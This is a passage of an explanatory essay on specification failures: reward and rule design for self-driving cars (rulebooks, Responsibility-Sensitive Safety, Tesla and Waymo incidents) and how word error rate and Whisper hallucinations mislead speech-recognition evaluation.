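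Trial-and-error tuning can hide a bad reward instead of fixing it. The designer adjusts the weights until the car drives acceptably with one learning algorithm, on one set of roads, after a certain amount of training. Nobody knows how the car will drive with the same weights if any of these change. Tuning may also explain why the review found no catastrophic loopholes, since designers would have noticed those and tuned them away.

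These were research systems, one of which played a racing game, and the researchers were mostly studying learning algorithms, not preparing cars for the road. We therefore can't infer from the review what weights a robotaxi company uses. But it shows that capable researchers can unknowingly publish a reward that favours crashing over parking, even when a few lines of arithmetic would have revealed the problem.

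### Rewards since the review

Later work has produced better self-driving systems without settling how to weight law, safety and progress. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found only one comprehensive way to validate a driving reward, a manual method with eight sanity checks. It considered some of the checks impractical because nobody can verify by hand that a reward never encourages bad behaviour in a task as complicated as driving. It suggested starting from software that automatically generates dangerous scenarios. The objection is fair for checks that look for loopholes, but comparing the reward for a crash with the reward for staying parked needs no such software.

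Some reward terms still in use can cause familiar problems. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, for example, a small bonus for every moment without a collision. Unless other terms outweigh it, a car can collect that bonus indefinitely by staying parked.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives the coefficients for two driving programs that have the same network and differ only in their rewards. The simpler reward has coefficients of 0.5 each for collisions and leaving the road, and nothing for comfort or keeping to the lane. The other has 3.0 each for collisions and leaving the road, 0.05 for comfort and 0.0038 for staying near the lane's centre. Designers choose these figures, however precise, and can justify them only by the driving they lead to or by a judgement of what matters.

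Another approach is to learn the reward. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) surveys ways to refine models that go from sensor data to a path in one network. It explains that learned rewards are meant for qualities that are hard to write as fixed rules. Some come from human feedback, but one system in the survey learned its reward from labels produced by a formula-based driving score. The value judgements in that formula then pass into the learned reward, where they are harder to see.

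Most driving rewards add all their terms into one number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) objects to this because it loses any fixed order of importance, so enough comfort or progress can compensate for a little more danger. Having a language model write the reward doesn't help, because the result is still one number. The paper instead develops a way to keep the goals separate and rank them, an idea that engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv, had already described for their own cars.

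### Ranked rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that gives every possible outcome a number, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A speed limit rule might count the seconds the car spends above 45 km/h, perhaps multiplied by how far it exceeds the limit. A rule against hurting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible. Uber's software in Tempe had no such priority, since it didn't brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

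A rulebook ranks these rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If "don't hit anything" ranks above "don't cross a double line", the car crosses the line to avoid a collision, no matter how much weight someone might give the lower-ranked rule.

The ranking can be incomplete. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that meets an obstacle and can stay blocked, squeeze past within its lane, cross the lane boundary to leave more room, or cross it by a longer route. Their rulebook puts "don't stay blocked" at the top and "keep the path short" at the bottom, with lane keeping and clearance in between, unranked relative to each other. Staying blocked is then the worst choice, and the longer detour is worse than the shorter one, but the rulebook doesn't rank squeezing past against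 crossing the boundary. If a regulator ranks lane keeping above clearance, the car squeezes past, and if clearance comes first, it takes the shorter detour.

Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage because a national rulebook can leave details to local rules and manufacturers. But it's an advantage only if someone has checked that every choice left open is acceptable. Otherwise, the gap could lead to an ordinary specification failure.

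A more serious difficulty with strict ranking is that even the smallest gain on a higher-ranked rule outweighs any loss on a lower-ranked one. If the rule against crossing a solid line ranks above avoiding delay, the car will wait behind a broken-down van for as long as the van is there, but if avoiding delay ranks higher, the car will cross the line to save a second. Similarly, every journey carries a slightly higher chance of a collision than staying parked, so a top-ranked rule to minimise that chance would keep the car parked.

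Designers can respond by building tolerances into the rules, for example by counting a car as blocked only after 30 seconds, or clearance as a violation only below a set distance. Censi and colleagues also let designers merge two rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. Both repairs work, but they bring back some of the numbers that the ranking was supposed to replace. The ranking still confines trade-offs to rules that somebody has deliberately put on the same level, so no gain in comfort can justify a collision.

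The measures used in the rules can also be poor proxies. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so if the Cruise car in San Francisco had applied the rule above, dragging the woman at 7.7 mph would have counted roughly a sixth as much as hitting her at 19 mph.

Censi and colleagues would ideally leave the order of the rules to national regulation after public discussion, but one of their examples shows how contentious that could become. To reflect liability, they rank avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that other people cause. If this order were applied strictly, with no higher rule about severity, a car would accept a terrible crash that was someone else's fault to avoid a minor one that was its own.

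Finally, adding a rule can change which behaviour the car prefers. Censi and colleagues prove that a new rule ranked below all the others preserves every existing strict preference, but a rule added anywhere else may not. Important new rules rarely belong in last place, so engineers have to recheck the car's behaviour each time they add one.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Three researchers at Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driving technology, proposed a narrower scheme called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Instead of ranking everything a car should care about, it sets a minimum standard of care, and the planner remains free to pursue speed and comfort within it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from five common-sense rules:

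1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't assume that others will give you the right of way.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) was designed as a standard that engineers could prove a car follows, because test driving alone would take too long. Its designers calculated that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show statistically that it causes a death less than once in a billion hours, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. A car on a busy motorway can't avoid every possible accident, since the cars around it could all swerve into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident, provided other road users behave within reasonable limits.

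For the first rule, those limits lead to a formula for the safe following distance:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at B or less. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

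Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car speeds up to 21.5 m/s and covers 10.4 m before it responds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The safe gap is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance falls to 38.5 m and the safe gap to about 24 m.

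Whenever the gap becomes too short, RSS requires the rear car to brake at a rate of at least b once its response time is over, and to keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car doing this never hits the one in front. The gap is still just sufficient at the moment it starts to become unsafe, so the car can always stop in time. When several cars are nearby, the car calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest.

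The proof holds only if its assumptions do. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the 24 m gap is 5 m too short in the worst case. Assuming harder braking would make the car safer but require larger gaps, and at the extreme it would have to treat every car ahead as already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say regulators should set the figures. RSS replaces an obscure choice of weights with a few quantities that regulators and the public can debate, such as how hard a driver should expect the car ahead to brake. This is an improvement, though choosing the figures is still a value judgement.

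Another objection, from *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), is that RSS states its rules in equations of motion and not in formal logic, so nobody can derive all their logical consequences. The paper offers a version of the rules in a logic of obligation and permission. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following RSS avoid collisions along the direction of travel, and extended the proof to working code. That answers much of the objection for following distance, but the fourth rule, about limited visibility, is harder to reduce to a formula everyone would accept.

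On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that the child had minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The car appears to have reacted well, but NHTSA also wanted to know how Waymo intended its cars to behave near schools at drop-off time. A lower approach speed might have prevented the collision, and how low it should have been depends on how likely the designers think it is that a child will run out.

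RSS also takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. No following-distance formula would have corrected the tracking fault in Uber's Tempe car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing separately, with independent sensor systems that engineers can test on recorded data.

The largest omission in RSS is much of traffic law, which it leaves out deliberately because it is about causing collisions. For example, a car can keep a safe distance from everything it detects and still drive through a stop sign.

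### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla deliberately programmed its software to favor progress over the letter of the law. From October 2020, cars with the test version of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. They did so only if the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, visibility was good enough, and the speed limit on every road into the junction was 30 mph or less. A stop sign requires a full stop, although many human drivers also roll through. In February 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. The company said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

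The cars did what their designers wanted, so this was a specification failure only if the ideal specification also includes what the law and other road users require. For a machine on a public road, the specification surely should include those requirements.

A weighted sum of penalties could have produced the same behaviour without anyone choosing it, if the penalty for an incomplete stop had been smaller than the penalty for the extra time a full stop takes. Tesla's rule was at least explicit, which made it easy to find and remove.

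Federal regulators continued to examine how Tesla's software obeys traffic law after the recall. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into reports of Teslas driving through red lights and into oncoming lanes. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* says 58 incident reports prompted the investigation. That count doesn't show whether the cars failed to detect the red lights or detected them and continued.

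### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm, and wait until the signals stop. This is one of the clearest traffic rules, yet during 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, repeatedly recorded Waymo cars driving past buses that were showing these signals.

*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented by late November. In one of them, according to BGR, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reports six incidents in Atlanta between May and November 11. By late January 2026, Blad reports, the counts had reached 23 in Austin and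 nine in Atlanta.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles, explains why its cars sometimes drove on after stopping for a school bus. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a stopped car sometimes classified itself as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved to get out of the way.

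The car's prediction was wrong, since a bus loading children usually isn't waiting for anyone to move. The design also let a courtesy to the bus override a rule that protects its passengers. In Censi and colleagues' terms, the two rules were in the wrong order or in no order at all. Waymo's repair changed the order so that a car would no longer prioritize moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

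The company traced the first known case to September 22, identified the behaviour in October and updated all its cars between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

This account explains only some of the incidents. The August software can't have caused any that happened in Atlanta before its release, and Waymo's report says that engineers were investigating an "increased" rate of passing school buses, which implies that the cars had sometimes done it before. The incidents also continued after the update, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* counted at least four more violations in Austin by January 23, 2026.

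The cause of one of these later incidents is partly known. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Four human-driven vehicles had passed the bus by then, and another followed the Waymo.

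Reordering the rules wouldn't have prevented this. The car already had the right priority and had stopped, but the design let one wrong answer from a person cancel the stop. Waymo could have required a second opinion, or had the car wait until its own cameras showed the arms folding in. Either would sometimes leave a car stuck behind a parked bus whose signals were off, so here too the designers had to weigh safety against delay. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on December 3, NHTSA had asked when the software or a remote agent could let a car proceed past a stopped bus.

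The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent answered "No", and the board has not yet determined a probable cause. The agent may have had a poor view or simply made a mistake. The other incidents after the update may not have involved remote assistance.

While engineers looked for a remedy, Waymo could have narrowed its operational design domain by keeping its cars off the road when school buses were running. The Austin district asked it to do so in November but, according to a district statement quoted by CBS News, Waymo refused. Waymo said its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters every week, and that it was confident they did better around school buses than human drivers, who had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. A fair comparison would require the number of encounters on each side, because human drivers in Austin vastly outnumber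 Waymo's cars. Human performance also isn't the only relevant standard, because a fault in shared software can repeat the same violation across the whole fleet, whereas a human who passes a bus may be careless or in a hurry.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency had found that most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished the software update. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's aim to "identify the causes" of those later reports, so NHTSA hadn't yet established them. NHTSA marked the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so the public can't tell how many happened after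 the update.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If the later incidents were concentrated in the winter, both statements could be true, and further software changes may have solved most of the problem. But a citation requires a camera or a witness, and someone willing to issue it, and schools were closed for part of that time. Counts of how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus after March, and how often they drove past it, would be much better evidence.

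## Does a low word error rate mean a transcript keeps what matters?

Designers of self-driving cars have to decide how much weight to give each kind of harm, but designers of speech recognisers mostly avoid that decision by using word error rate, which weights every word equally.

### How a recogniser turns audio into words

A microphone records air pressure thousands of times a second. Software cuts the recording into short slices, measures the energy at each pitch in each slice, and passes the results to a neural network that produces text. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) describes three designs now in use. A connectionist temporal classification (CTC) recogniser gives every slice a probability for each letter and then merges repeats, so that "ppaaiin" becomes "pain". An encoder-decoder, such as OpenAI's Whisper, produces the text piece by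 piece, basing each piece on the audio and the words already written. The newest design feeds the audio into a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text.

Context helps a recogniser tell "chest" from "chess", which sound nearly alike, because "chest pain" is a far more common phrase than "chess pain". But context can also lead it to write a common phrase when the speaker said an unusual one.

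All these systems learn from recordings paired with transcripts. In recognisers that produce a transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the usual training loss is the sum of −log p over the transcript's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Every token counts equally, so training gives "not" no more weight than "um".

### What the score counts

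To calculate word error rate (WER), a program lines up the recogniser's transcript with a reference transcript, usually written by a person, and finds the smallest number of changes that separates them:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%.

Suppose a doctor dictates "patient denies chest pain", meaning that the patient reports none. If the recogniser writes "patient has chest pain", one word in four is wrong, so the word error rate is 25%. The rate is also 25% for "patient denies chess pain". Most readers would recognise "chess" as a slip, but "has" reverses the meaning and leaves an ordinary sentence that nobody has a reason to check. Similarly, if the doctor dictates "take um metoprolol daily", the word error rate is 25% whether the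 recogniser leaves out "um" or the name of the heart drug.

Evaluators often delete fillers before scoring because transcribers handle them inconsistently. This is reasonable for "um". It is risky for "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can be a patient's whole answer to a question, because the score then leaves out any errors in recognising them. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical uses, reports that Google's and Amazon's systems misrecognised such sounds in over 90% of cases.

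A buyer who chooses by overall word error rate can also pick the wrong product. *Decoding disparities* compared four recognisers on conversations between patients and home-care nurses. Amazon's general service had the lowest overall rate, but it got 61% of medical names wrong, compared with 46% for Amazon's medical version. The general service also had a much higher error rate on short utterances (86% for those under five words, 37% for those over eleven), mainly because it assigned words to the wrong speaker. The overall rate counts every word equally, so a long anecdote affects it much more than a one-word answer such as "no".

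### Averages over speakers

Suppose a speech recogniser has a word error rate of 8% for 90 people in a test and 28% for the other 10. If everyone says the same number of words, the overall rate is 10%, and the recogniser passes if the limit is 10%.

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, compared error rates for Black and white speakers. They ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through commercial services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used 2,141 snippets from each group, 19.8 hours in total, matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's service was the most accurate, with rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. If a word error rate above 50% makes a transcript unusable, 23% of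 the Black speakers' snippets had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

Recognisers of that period generally used an acoustic model to interpret sounds and a language model to predict likely sequences of words. Koenecke and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in each. Vocabulary didn't explain it, since the services could produce 98% to 99% of the words that either group used. Word order and grammar didn't seem to explain it either. The researchers had no access to the companies' language models, but three public ones predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better than the white speakers'. They also compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, and the error rates were still roughly twice as high for Black speakers. They concluded that the acoustic models caused the gap, probably because companies had trained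 them on too little speech from Black people.

All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so region could explain part of the gap. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared only speakers from the Pacific Northwest. It tested four commercial systems as they stood in 2022 and found average word error rates of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. This is weak support for the acoustic explanation, because each group had only four speakers and IBM's system had the same error rate for both.

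Greater accuracy has not closed this gap in newer systems. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine downloadable recognisers on recordings of Americans reading the same prompted sentences, and all nine had their highest word error rate for Black speakers. The most accurate, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a rate of 8.5% for Black speakers, about three times the 2.8% for white speakers. These rates aren't comparable with the 2020 ones, because people speak more clearly when they read aloud than when they talk freely.

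The ratio between two groups' error rates can also mislead. The largest Whisper model had error rates of 10.3% and 9.4%, too close for the test to distinguish, but it made more errors than Qwen for both groups. Developers therefore need to report each group's error rate as well as the gap.

A speech recogniser can have a lower average word error rate than another but make more errors for speakers with some accents. On a collection of volunteers' recordings, the overall rate was 11.0% for the largest Whisper model and 16.6% for the smallest one tested. For speakers with Indian accents, the rate was 19.0% with the largest model and 17.6% with the smallest. About half of the largest model's errors on their speech were inserted words. Developers often compare recognisers on the public Open ASR Leaderboard, but *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) notes that North American and British English dominate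 the leaderboard's recordings.

The differences are larger still for people with dysarthria, a disorder of the nerves and muscles that control speech. Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*. The leading services had word error rates of 1% to 2% for mild dysarthria, but every service exceeded 51% for severe dysarthria. The study had only eight speakers, four with severe dysarthria, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast is too large to be a quirk of the sample. Some people with conditions that cause dysarthria also have limited use of their hands, so voice control may be their best way to operate a computer.

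These failures involve a fault in the specification as well as inaccuracy. A recogniser that made no errors would have no gaps between groups, but real recognisers do make errors, and a target stated as an overall average allows them to fall mostly on a few people. If each group had a separate error limit, developers would have to improve the recogniser or state whom it doesn't work for.

### Which transcript is correct?

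Word error rate also depends on what the reference transcript includes. Suppose someone says, "Set a, set an alarm for six, um, no, seven." A verbatim transcript keeps all ten words, while an intended transcript keeps only what the speaker meant. Which is better depends on how the transcript will be used.

| Use | Suitable output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Court record | "Set a, set an alarm for six, um, no, seven." | A hesitation or correction may affect whether a court believes a witness |
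| Dictation | "Set an alarm for seven." | The speaker wants finished text |
| Live captions | "Set an alarm for six, no, seven." | Viewers have to read quickly but also follow the speaker |
| Voice command | An alarm that rings at seven | Only the action matters |

If a recogniser outputs "Set an alarm for seven" and the reference is verbatim, it has deleted five of the ten words, so its word error rate is 50%. If it outputs all ten words and the reference is the intended version, it has inserted five words into a five-word sentence, so its error rate is 100%. The recogniser recognised every word correctly in both cases. "Set an alarm for six" would wake the speaker an hour early, but its error rate is 50% against the verbatim reference, the same as the correct command's, and only 20% against the intended one.

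Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, measured this effect on two standard test sets. Verbatim and intended transcripts of the same recordings differed by 3.7% on TED talks and 12.1% on business meetings. They attribute about 60% of Whisper's word error rate on the meetings to style and the rest to lost content. The 60% may be somewhat too high, because they count only missing words as lost content and treat any words Whisper wrongly added as style. McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, scored recognisers against several references in different styles and also found that published rates probably overstate content errors by a wide margin.

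The choice of reference transcript can change which recogniser scores best on stuttered speech. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) tested 11 recognisers in *What Counts as an Error?*. NVIDIA's Canary had the lowest word error rate against intended transcripts, at 13.9%. A CTC recogniser from the same company had the lowest against verbatim transcripts, at 17.2%, but came fifth against intended ones. The researchers say NVIDIA trained these models on the same data, so they think the difference comes from their design. A recogniser that uses the words it has already written tends to leave out repetitions, while a CTC recogniser stays closer to the sounds.

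*Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists. Most of the respondents who stutter found intended transcripts, which record what the speaker meant to say, more useful because they want to communicate. The pathologists preferred verbatim transcripts because they need the repetitions to assess a patient. No single ranking of recognisers can serve both groups, yet the paper also reviewed 228 papers on stuttered speech and found that few of those on recognition specified which kind of transcript the recogniser should produce.

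The choice between verbatim and intended transcripts affects training as well as scoring. Wagner and colleagues trained versions of Whisper on different mixtures of the two. When between 15% and 85% of the transcripts were verbatim, the model sometimes included hesitations and repetitions and sometimes left them out, and users had no way to choose. The task was underspecified because the training transcripts weren't labeled by style. The researchers then tagged each training transcript with its style, which also let users request either one. With only 10% verbatim transcripts, the tagged model scored about 80% on a measure of how well it captured hesitations and repetitions, while the untagged model scored 2%.

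Style includes decisions about dialect. One of the Black speakers in Koenecke and colleagues' recordings said "he a pastor", which is grammatical in African American English. A transcriber who writes "he's a pastor" has changed the speaker's words, and a recogniser trained on such transcripts learns to do the same. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared four professional transcripts of the same ten hours of African American English. Linguists wrote one, and the other three came from two transcription companies. Any two of the transcripts differed by 10% to 20%. One company told transcribers in its style guide to follow English grammar conventions and also to preserve the integrity of what was spoken, which doesn't settle how to transcribe "he a pastor".

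Koenecke and colleagues took their recordings of Black speakers from the same collection of interviews, so some of the 35% error rate may reflect disagreements about style. But style is unlikely to explain the racial gap, because they removed fillers and standardised spellings such as "gonna" before scoring, and the gap was just as large on phrases with identical reference transcripts.

### Other ways to score a transcript

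Character error rate applies the same formula to letters and spaces, so a nearly correct word adds less to the rate than a completely wrong one. "Patient denies chest pain" has 25 characters. Writing "chess" for "chest" changes one of them, for a rate of 4%, and writing "has" for "denies" takes five changes, for a rate of 20%. Here the more dangerous error gets the higher rate, but only because of the spelling. Turning "hypertension" into "hypotension", its opposite, takes two changes, while turning "medicine" into "medication", which means nearly the same thing, takes four.

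Other measures, such as BERTScore and SemDist, use a language model to convert words or sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers that should be similar for texts with similar meanings. A language model can also compare two transcripts and choose the better one.

Two studies compared these measures with human preferences. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, showed people an English reference and two machine transcripts, and asked which better kept the meaning and was easier to read. Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation*, used similar judgements of French transcripts. The table shows the share of cases in which each measure gave a better score to the transcript people preferred.

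| Measure | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 75% | 63% |
| Character error rate | 86% | 77% |
| Best SemDist version | Slightly above 86% | 90% |
| Language model as judge (GPT-4.1) | Not tested | 94% |

These figures cover only the cases where everyone who judged them agreed, fewer than half of the English ones. Across all the French cases, GPT-4.1's agreement falls to 79%. Word error rate probably does badly partly because it produces so many ties, as in the chest pain example. In the English study, SemDist's small advantage over character error rate could be due to chance. The recordings were also audiobooks, so no transcription error could have hurt a patient.

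In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians read 298 wrongly transcribed patient utterances from real and mock consultations and rated whether each error would change their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate tracked these ratings poorly. The embedding measures did somewhat better, but not well enough to rely on. "Some mild pain" and "no mild pain" share most of their words and concern the same symptom, so a measure of similarity can easily miss the difference. A measure that matches readers' general preferences may therefore miss dangerous errors.

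Embedding measures can also be unreliable on short phrases. In Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki's test, one recogniser transcribed "you're a bully" as "your your bullet", which still got a BERTScore of 0.84 out of 1. In Alsayegh and Masood's study of dysarthric speech, the embedding measures mostly gave the same information as word error rate. They added information mainly for transcripts that had many wrong words but kept part of the meaning.

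Using a language model as the judge looks more promising. Ellis and colleagues tuned the instructions for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to reproduce clinicians' ratings, with heavy penalties for missing a serious error. On 50 test cases, it matched the ratings the clinicians agreed on after discussion 90% of the time, compared with 94% and 80% for the clinicians' initial ratings. *Interactive ASR* (2026) tested whether a language model could judge if a transcript kept the meaning, and reports a correlation of 0.83 with a human consensus on 120 pairs of transcripts. Both tests are small, and a hospital would need to know how often the model misses the rare errors that matter most.

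Developers can instead give important words more weight. If "denies" counts ten times as much as each other word in "patient denies chest pain", getting only "denies" wrong gives a weighted error rate of 10/13, or 77%, and getting only "chest" wrong gives 1/13, or 8%. Someone has to choose the weights, as with a car's planner, and any list of important words will leave some out. The measure also needs a rule for inserted words, since an extra "not" isn't in the reference transcript and so has no weight.

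For voice commands, developers can ignore the transcript and measure task success, such as whether an alarm rings at the time the user asked for. Task success is the closest of these measures to what users want, and Bañeras-Roux and colleagues point out that a lower word error rate doesn't necessarily improve it. But every task needs its own test, and a company that sells a general speech recogniser can't foresee every task its customers will use it for.

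### Why developers still use word error rate

Word error rate takes little computation and is easy to understand, and anyone who applies the same cleanup rules to the same two transcripts gets the same number. Researchers can also compare it with decades of earlier results, and Alsayegh and Masood kept it as their main measure of accuracy for comparability. Embedding scores depend on the language model and layer researchers choose, and a similarity of 0.86 has no obvious meaning. A language model used as a judge costs more to run, and its maker may change or withdraw it.

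Sharma and colleagues recommend reporting character error rate by default and using a tested measure of meaning as a second check. Their evidence supports this for transcripts meant for general reading, but medical transcripts need a check designed to catch errors that could harm patients.

Word error rate works well enough for large differences, such as ruling out a recogniser that gets half of a person's words wrong. It is much less informative for choosing between two good recognisers, because the harm then depends almost entirely on which words they get wrong.

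## Why do speech recognisers write words nobody said?

Word error rate divides a recogniser's errors by the number of words spoken, so it is undefined for a recording of an empty room. The correct transcript of that recording is blank, and any text is a hallucination, meaning output that corresponds to nothing in the audio. A recogniser can therefore score very well on the usual tests and still write whole sentences when nobody is speaking.

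### How silence becomes a sentence

The best-studied example is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. One version, large-v3, is still downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026). OpenAI trained the original on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, paired with whatever transcripts came with it (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*).

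Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments. At each step its decoder, the part that writes the transcript, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the audio and the text so far. In the simplest setting, the software then writes the most probable token.

Suppose a segment contains only the hum of a fridge, and the decoder gives "thank" a probability of 30%, gives ending the transcript 25%, and splits the rest among thousands of other tokens. The software writes "thank". The decoder then gives "you" a probability of 95%, because "you" nearly always follows "thank", whatever is on the recording. Relying on context usually helps, but this segment has no speech to correct the guess.

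OpenAI specified that Whisper should write nothing when nobody speaks. The training objective included a special marker for segments without speech and penalised Whisper for failing to predict it. But Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on only a sample of the silent segments they had, and found that the marker's probability alone didn't reliably identify silence.

Whisper's training data probably taught it to write some words that nobody had said. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech and got words or numbers for 40.3% of them. Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up 35% of the hallucinations. Others credited the subtitles to the Amara.org community. Lines like these come from video captions. If a captioner put them over closing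 music, training rewarded Whisper for writing them even though nobody had said them. Radford and colleagues had already seen a similar effect in early versions, which guessed speakers' names because many transcripts included them. Some extra training on transcripts without names solved that problem.

The last part is decoding, the rules for turning probabilities into text. OpenAI's software treats a segment as silent only if the marker's probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the text is below −1. In the fridge example, the average log-probability of the two words is (ln 0.30 + ln 0.95) / 2, or about −0.63, so "thank you" stays in the transcript even if the marker's probability is 0.9. The rule keeps faint speech from being deleted, but it lets stock phrases through. Some companies run Whisper without this check because vLLM, a popular program for serving models, doesn't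 offer these settings, according to Zolkepli.

Whisper hallucinates partly because it learned its training data imperfectly and partly because some of that data specified the wrong output. A model that had learned the data perfectly would have output the no-speech marker for every segment labelled as silent, but it would also have reproduced every caption that nobody spoke.

The design of the decoder seems to matter too. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested speech recognisers on 8,732 short clips of city sounds such as air conditioners and street music. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of the clips, and a CTC recogniser for 13.52%. A CTC recogniser can label any slice of audio as blank, and it doesn't build on the words it has already written. The two models also had different training data, so the design may not explain the whole gap.

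### What Whisper added to people's speech

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for hallucinations in ordinary interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text tends to change from one run to the next, so they looked for segments whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand.

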